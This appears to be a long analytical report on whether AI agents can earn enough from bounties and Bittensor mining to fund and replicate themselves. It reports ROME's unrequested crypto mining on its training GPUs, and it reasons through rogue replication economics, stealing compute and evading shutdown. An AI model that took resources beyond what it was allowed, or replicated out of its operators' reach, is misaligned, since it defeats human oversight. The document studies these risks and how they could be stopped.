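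### Hunting for bounties

Bounties on open-source software resemble a subnet contest. A project offers money for a particular change, and anyone can submit one. In the spring of 2026, a post on X described an agent that had worked unsupervised for 22 hours, found a bounty, completed it and received $16.88. ztc00 reports in *Testing Claude's ability to earn money on open-source bounties* that the agent used 22 million tokens of text in the process.

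Whether the agent made a profit depends on the model it used. At 22 million tokens, it would have broken even at 77 cents per million. DeepSeek V4 Flash on Chutes cost less than that for input tokens and more for output tokens, so the agent might have made a small profit with a cheap model but would have lost money with an expensive one. Other people turned the single payment of $16.88 into a claim of $506, almost exactly 30 times as much. Clawdbytes (2026) traces that figure to an assumption of 30 agents working in parallel on flat-rate subscriptions.

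A developer then tried to repeat the result with Anthropic's Claude and a budget of $20, but the project had earned nothing after 48 hours. AIToolly's *Experimenting with Claude AI for Open-Source Bounties* (2026) says the project examined 60 requests for work and a person checked the agent's actions. Clawdbytes puts the number of requests at 80, perhaps from a later count.

The main obstacle was competition. Each genuine bounty had attracted between 8 and 158 attempts, often within hours. The one with 158 attempts was worth $170, an average of $1.08 per attempt if the project paid one of them. Projects had reserved other bounties for people they might hire, and some bounties paid only $1, less than the tokens would cost. The developer wrote a program to find bounties that others had claimed and abandoned, but three scans over two days found none that were ready to take. The experiment is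 therefore better evidence of how crowded the market was than of how well Claude can write code.

OpenLife's agent sami had also tried this market. In a post about its first days, *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night*, sami wrote that its human had given it access to an account and told it to make money. It went after four bounties worth $50 to $200 each. If any of them paid, the money wasn't enough for sami to do without the allowance.

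SOURCE // LABS reports a more successful attempt, in which an agent made 240 submissions in 96 hours, had 72 accepted, and earned $500 to $800. All the income came after the second day, when the operator told the agent to concentrate on reputable projects. That advice is plausible, and the income would have paid for several days of GPU time. But the results table omits costs, and the accepted, rejected and open submissions add up to 250, ten more than the agent submitted. The report also gives the earnings only as a range, though someone who had received the money would normally know the exact amount.

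Volner, in *How an AI Agent Earned Its First Crypto*, describes an agent that turned $50 into a "$5,850 revenue pipeline". A pipeline is money the agent may receive later, so it can't yet pay for compute. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That comes to $29 a day, enough for the $24 of inference in the running example but not for a GPU as well. The report covers only one week, and a website could stop paying for mass-produced posts at any time.

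### ROME and compute that somebody else pays for

In 2025, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained an agent model called ROME. During training, the cloud provider's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's servers. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), they first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, then matched the alert times to their logs and found that the traffic came from episodes in which the model was running code. The model had, among other things, used some of the training GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and its tasks didn't require it.

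No published source shows how much cryptocurrency ROME mined or who would have received it, and nobody outside the team seems to have checked the logs. The team attributes the behavior to training by trial and reward, which can reinforce actions nobody intended. There is no evidence that ROME mined to pay for its own operation, or that it spent anything it mined. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the team tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

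ROME had no compute bill. When somebody else pays for the hardware, almost any income is profit for the agent, even if it mines inefficiently. The rented card in the Chutes example lost $36.80 a day, but it would have made $17.20 a day without the $54 rent. (This only illustrates the arithmetic, because a hijacked training server would not pass Chutes' hardware checks.) The owner will want the machines back, though, and in ROME's case a firewall built for ordinary security threats raised the alarm.

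### Who kept the accounts

| Case | Starting money | Reported income | Length of run | Costs in the accounts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steeves's six agents | About $10,000 for trading | Trading profits, amount unpublished | Not stated | None published | Steeves and TAO Daily |
| Synth City | Not stated | None stated | 26 experiments | None published | TAO Daily |
| Hosted subnet miners | Deposit from a user | None stated | Not stated | None published | TAO Daily |
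| OpenLife | $600, then $15 a day | $5 on an agent's own initiative | About 12 weeks | Model calls, but not human help | The researchers |
| First bounty agent | Not stated | $16.88 | 22 hours | Number of tokens, but not their price | A post on X |
| Repeat with Claude | $20 | $0 | 48 hours | Tokens | The developer |
| 96-hour bounty run | Not stated | $500 to $800 | 96 hours | None | SOURCE // LABS |
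| ROME | The team's GPUs | None stated | Parts of several training runs | None, since the team paid | The training team |

None of these cases had an independent auditor. The two experiments with a fixed budget and a complete result were OpenLife and the repeat with Claude, and neither covered its costs. Most of the encouraging reports leave out the costs.

Successful agents are also more likely to get a write-up. In the memecoin contest, 16.2% of the 3,505 accounts, or about 570, made a profit. If only the owners of those accounts had written about their results, readers would have found about 570 success stories and no failures, even though the typical account lost half its value. Someone like Steeves, with two traders that each had a 15% chance of a profitable week, would have at least one winner in 28% of weeks if the traders' results were independent.

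Successes can also go unreported. A miner with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret, since rivals could copy the method and reduce the miner's earnings. Bittensor's public records don't show which miners are AI agents, so some agents could already be covering their costs unnoticed. A lack of published successes is therefore weaker evidence against self-funding than it would be in a field where people gain by publishing.

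### How much stronger models change

Most of these attempts used models that are no longer among the strongest. Qu and colleagues were cautious partly because of results on the Remote Labor Index. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent completed only 2.5% of its projects to a professional standard. The test contains 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video, for which clients paid more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work.

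Scores rose quickly after the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also gives the spending limit for each project, which allows a rough comparison of income and cost. The average project was worth about $583. The table assumes the client pays the full price for acceptable work and nothing otherwise.

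| Model | Acceptable work | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $36 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $49 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 |

Agents often finished below the limit, so any of the three might have made a small profit if given all 240 jobs. At the launch score of 2.5%, an attempt would have brought in only about $15. The calculation also treats cheap and expensive projects as equally likely to succeed, which roughly fits the results, since the success rate was no lower on projects that had taken people longer.

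A freelance agent would have to win jobs, usually against people with a work history. It would do much better if it could predict which jobs it would complete well, but models are poor judges of this kind of work. An automated judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as the human judges did. On subnets such as Ridges, an agent can run the tests itself before it pays to enter, so it would waste fewer attempts.

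The newest models are also good at running a business in simulation. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), an agent manages a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days among other AI-run companies. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged $15,925 in net income and used $42 of inference, while GPT-6 Astra averaged $14,369 and used $116. Inference cost less than 1% of income for both, a far better ratio than in any of the real cases. However, the simulation supplied a working business with suppliers and buyers, while OpenLife's agents had trouble finding even one customer.

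Testing one of these models on a real subnet would not be hard. Someone could give it a fixed sum, let it choose its work, and publish its income from token sales alongside its bills for GPUs, inference and registration. Nobody seems to have published such a test yet.

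## Whether one paying agent could grow into many

A miner with a surplus can save money to start a copy of itself. If the surplus is s dollars a day and a copy costs K dollars to start, the next copy takes K/s days to fund. In the example of a miner's first month, the miner eventually earned $90 a day, spent $78, and needed $294 in cash to get through its first week. With a surplus of $12 a day, it could fund a copy every 24.5 days.

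Suppose the agent spends all its savings on copies, and each copy earns and spends the same amounts. The first agent rebuilds its original $294 by day 31 and uses it to start a copy. It then starts another every 24.5 days, and its copies make their own copies on the same schedule. After a year there would be about 6,700 miners. But the $90 was invented, and the calculation assumes that no miner ever fails. The rented card on Chutes lost $36.80 a day, so each copy of that business would add to the loss.

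The calculation also assumes that each miner keeps earning $90 however many join, which can't be true when a subnet's payout is fixed.

### How a fixed payout limits copies

The free-entry limit for GPUs also applies to copies of an agent. If a subnet pays its miners P dollars a day in total and each miner costs c dollars a day to run, the number of miners stops growing near P/c.

Suppose the agent shares $9,000 a day with 99 other miners, so that each earns $90. If each miner costs $78 a day to run, the subnet can support 115 miners. The agent could then add 15 copies of itself if no other miners join or leave.

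| Miners the agent runs | Pay per miner | Combined profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.00 | $12 |
| 4 | $87.38 | $38 |
| 8 | $84.11 | $49 |
| 12 | $81.08 | $37 |
| 16 | $78.26 | $4 |

The group earns most with eight miners. A ninth would make a small profit but reduce the other eight's profit by slightly more, so copies that share a wallet should stop at eight. Qu and colleagues also describe copies that each have their own wallet and keep everything they earn. These copies might keep multiplying until there were 16, since each new one would still cover its own costs, but the group would lose nearly all its profit.

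The agent could expand further if its miners cost less to run than its competitors' miners, because falling pay would drive those competitors out first. But another operator's agents could take the places they left if their costs were equally low.

Expanding quickly also raises the registration fee. If ten copies registered one after another on the same subnet, starting from a burn of $96, they would pay about $3,350 in total, compared with $960 if the fee stayed at $96.

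Less than half of a growing group's spending goes to running its agents. The eight miners in the table cost $624 a day, of which $192 pays for the agents' own inference. Most of the rest pays for GPUs that do the subnet's work. One agent could probably manage all eight servers, so the group's business could grow without adding agents.

On a winner-takes-all subnet such as Ridges, running more copies would give an agent more attempts at the prize, but only one copy could hold it at a time. With the prize of $20,700 a day, the agent could rent about 220 H100s at November's median price, but only until a rival won.

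### What the whole network could pay for

Bittensor's total miner pay is a rough ceiling on what one operator could earn there. The lower of the two earlier estimates of that pay is 1,476 TAO a day, worth about $283,000 at the price of $192.07 that Brooks reported for 16 November 2026.

How many GPUs that would rent depends on the price the operator pays. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed rentals with a median of advertised prices. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so a small customer may pay more than the index price.

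| H100 rent per hour | What the price represents | H100s that $283,000 a day would rent |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | A round, optimistic assumption | 5,900 |
| $2.74 | Completed rentals, mid-October | 4,310 |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, mid-October | 3,350 |
| $3.92 | Median listed price, November | 3,010 |

GPU rents may be falling toward the optimistic end of the table. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that GPU supply had "gone to zero". More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Cheaper GPUs would raise the ceiling but also let in more competitors, so an individual miner might be no better off.

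The price of TAO could easily have fallen instead. If it lost a quarter of its November value in the December sell-off, as several smaller cryptocurrencies did, the same pay in TAO would rent about 3,230 H100s at $2.74 an hour.

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considered a much larger operation, in which rogue agents (those outside anyone's control) have computing power equal to 10,000 H100s. Renting that many at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $658,000 a day. On the estimate above, all of Bittensor's miner pay would cover 43% of that.

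The higher estimate, based on the market value of the alpha that miners receive, was up to 3,840 TAO a day, or $738,000 at November's TAO price. That would be enough to rent about 11,200 H100s at $2.74 an hour, more than in METR's scenario. But this estimate doesn't account for miner burn and assumes the operator could sell all its alpha at August's prices.

Both estimates assume one operator earns all the pay. An operator earning 1% could rent between 43 and 112 H100s at the same price. One percent of 1,476 TAO is about 15 TAO a day, and the ten best-paid miners on Chutes each earned at least 10 TAO in the one-day snapshot, so a successful miner could earn a share that size. The operator would still have to use most of those GPUs to earn the money.

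An agent could also earn tokens on networks other than Bittensor. Pearl's miners shared about $640,000 a day at June's price, and the same number of tokens would have been worth $1.8 million at July's. Income from all the token networks together could therefore, in principle, pay for more than 10,000 H100s. But an operator that took over a whole network would probably destroy much of the token's value. On Bittensor, investors might stop buying alpha if one unknown operator did all the mining. On Pearl, which relies on miners to add blocks as Bitcoin does, an operator with most of the computing power could also reverse recent payments.

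### How much a miner needs in reserve

An agent that spends every surplus dollar on copies has nothing left when its income falls. Short failures are fairly cheap on a subnet that scores seven days of work. If the miner in the example goes offline for a day, it loses a seventh of its pay for a week, or $90. Its usual surplus covers all but $6 of that, which must come from savings. A three-day failure would take $162 from savings.

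A miner that loses its slot must pay the burn again and rebuild its record, which costs another $294 at the original prices.

A long fall in the token price is worse still. Bevah's reported price for TAO fell 27% between 7 September and 16 November. The same percentage fall would cut the miner's income from $90 to about $65 a day, while its costs stayed at $78. The miner would lose almost $13 a day until the price recovered or enough other miners left.

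Suppose the low price lasts 60 days and the miner also loses its slot once during that time.

| Expense | Amount |
|---|---|
| Daily losses for 60 days | $764 |
| New registration burn, 0.5 TAO at the lower price | $70 |
| Pay lost while rebuilding its record | $196 |
| **Reserve needed** | **$1,030** |

The reserve equals about 13 days of running costs. If a rush of registrations had raised the burn tenfold, the miner would need a reserve of about 21 days of running costs. In normal conditions the miner saves $12 a day, so even the 13-day reserve takes 86 days to build.

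Keeping that reserve greatly slows growth. If each miner saved $1,030 before starting any copies, the first copy would begin on day 116 instead of day 31. After a year there would be 34 miners instead of 6,700, even if pay never fell as more joined.

Copies could lend each other money after an eviction, since they are unlikely to all lose their slots at once. But they couldn't protect each other from a fall in TAO's price, because all their incomes would drop together. A flaw in shared software could also stop them all at the same time.

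### A simulated fleet that bought its own servers

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* tested this kind of growth in a simulation. Its system, EternalSeedBox, distributes freely licensed videos. Every 12 hours, each server checks its funds, then extends its lease, buys a server for a copy, or waits. A server with less than two days of rent left sends its remaining bitcoin to the richest server it can find.

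A server may copy itself only if it would still have enough money for

60 × (1 + c) days

of rent afterward, where c is an inherited "caution" value. The original server has a caution of 0.5 and must keep 90 days of rent. Its copy receives 30 days of prepaid rent and 40% of the bitcoin left after the parent has paid for it. The copy's caution differs slightly from its parent's, so the fleet can evolve toward larger or smaller reserves.

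In one run, the original server started with €10,000 and had no further income. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Each server cost €98 for 30 days, so the money bought about 3,061 server-days however many machines shared it. Without copying itself, the original server could have run for more than eight years.

In the other run, the fleet had an income and kept roughly 40 to 80 servers running for most of 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The researchers set the income at ten times the rent because the test network was losing about half of the payments, so a server still received about five times its rent while payments were on. The run shows that the software can keep replacing servers when there is plenty of money, but the researchers assumed that income and did not test whether the fleet could earn it.

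The researchers also increased the total payout as the number of servers grew, so a new server didn't reduce the income of existing ones. On a subnet with a fixed payout, it would. The researchers' computer could handle only 60 to 80 simulated servers, so they stopped payments when the fleet reached 60 and restarted them when it fell to 40.

During periods with income, servers with low caution reproduced about 50% faster than those with high caution. When payments stopped, the cautious servers died slightly more often, although they had been expected to survive better. The researchers suggest that the breaks were too short for larger reserves to help. If so, copies that keep little in reserve could come to make up most of a population of agents during a good market, and many of them could then die in a long downturn.

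A real fleet would also need paying customers. Storing data on the simulated fleet cost about €241 per terabyte a month, roughly ten times the cost of commercial storage, because the fleet rented ordinary servers at retail prices. The researchers hope that some users would pay extra for files that are hard to remove.

EternalSeedBox is vulnerable to shutdown because it gets all its servers from one marketplace and updates them from one code repository. The servers check the repository every minute and install whatever they find without verifying a signature, so anyone who controlled the repository could shut down the fleet.

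### Would paying for compute make agents easier to stop?

METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents replicating on a large scale. Its analysis doesn't depend on token mining, because METR identifies crime as a source of larger incomes. The limits on Bittensor's payouts therefore don't refute the finding, but they suggest that mining alone would be a poor way to reach that scale.

Some critics accept that crime would be hard to prevent but think authorities could then stop agents from paying for compute. A larger group of agents has to rent more machines, which creates more payments and gives more companies a chance to notice. Renting 10,000 H100s, or 1,250 eight-GPU servers, would cost about $240 million a year at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

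Others reply that a complete block would be difficult because GPUs are available from many companies in many countries, some of which ask customers for little identification. A few servers could easily escape attention. This reply is less convincing for thousands of servers, since even a lax provider has reason to question a customer that large. The critics' case is therefore stronger against a large population of agents than against one agent that pays a modest bill on time.

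To reach the replication-persistent level that Qu and colleagues describe, agents must start copies faster than people shut agents down. In the running example, a miner can fund a copy every 24.5 days at best. If agents last less than that on average, their numbers will fall. Providers and validators wouldn't have to find every agent, as long as they removed agents faster than the remaining ones could pay for replacements. Crowding on a subnet would help, because each agent would have a smaller surplus and take longer to fund a copy.

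Critics also question whether surviving agents would matter much. The agents would have far less computing power than the leading AI companies, which will be running many more models, some on sensitive work. One answer is that even a small population could make it harder to slow AI development after a serious incident, because a pause that companies agreed to wouldn't bind the agents. This would only be true if the agents could improve themselves on limited hardware.

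Agents might also steal compute rather than pay for it. Nanos and colleagues quote a September warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that rogue agents would try to take over a specialized GPU cloud to run more copies. An agent that succeeded could get many more GPUs than a miner could rent, at least until the cloud company noticed. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into other systems and escaped their own restrictions, but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps close.

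A human-owned business would probably copy an agent on a large scale before an independent agent copied itself that way. If an agent can earn more than it costs, its owner has a reason to run more of them and keep the profit. Those copies would compete with the independent agent for the same payouts, and they could use the owner's credit, bank account and hardware. By the time the independent agent had saved enough to expand, much of the profit might already be gone.

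### Small earnings as seed money

Token income could still matter to an agent that doesn't try to multiply. The $41,000 that a Ridges winner might earn in two days would cover nearly five years of inference at $24 a day. Even a surplus of $12 a day would add up to $4,380 a year if it lasted. An agent could use this money to keep running while it looked for better work, or to pay for servers and tools before a larger business, legal or not, brought in any income.

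The agent would still need money for its first registration burn or entry fee. A sponsor willing to give it $25 might also give it $500, and mining would then add little.

For some agents, being able to receive the money could matter more than the amount. Phone checks and payment services blocked the OpenLife agents, while Bittensor pays whoever holds the miner's key. Token work could therefore give an agent its first usable income, even when a human freelancer would find the pay too low.

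### What owners and validators could do

A subnet's owner can slow copying by making entry more expensive. If the price of a slot rose from $96 to 10 TAO, most of it as a returnable deposit, a copy would need about $2,100 instead of $294. An agent with a surplus of $12 a day would take 176 days to save that much, instead of 24.5. The higher price would also keep out honest miners with little money, so an owner would need a strong reason to set it.

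A scoring rule could also remove the advantage of having many copies without identifying who runs them. Templar's squared scores had this effect, but such a rule wouldn't stop an agent from expanding a single large miner.

Copies are easier to detect than a single agent. If a parent sends TAO to a new miner, the payment appears on the public ledger. Several miners that register together and fail in the same way probably share an operator. Validators could use these patterns to lower the whole group's scores, but they might penalize a company run by people by mistake, since it could also pay for many miners from one wallet and run the same software on all of them.

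Owners and validators might act against the agents because they sell their tokens, rather than because they are AIs. A large group of agents that sold most of their alpha to pay rent would put steady downward pressure on its price. Owners and validators also hold alpha, so they would have a financial reason to prefer miners who sell less, although they would lose some of the benefit if those miners charged more or did worse work.

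Even if validators cut off an agent's income by scoring it at zero, they can't take back the TAO already in its wallet. The agent could keep spending that TAO until none was left or compute providers refused to serve it.
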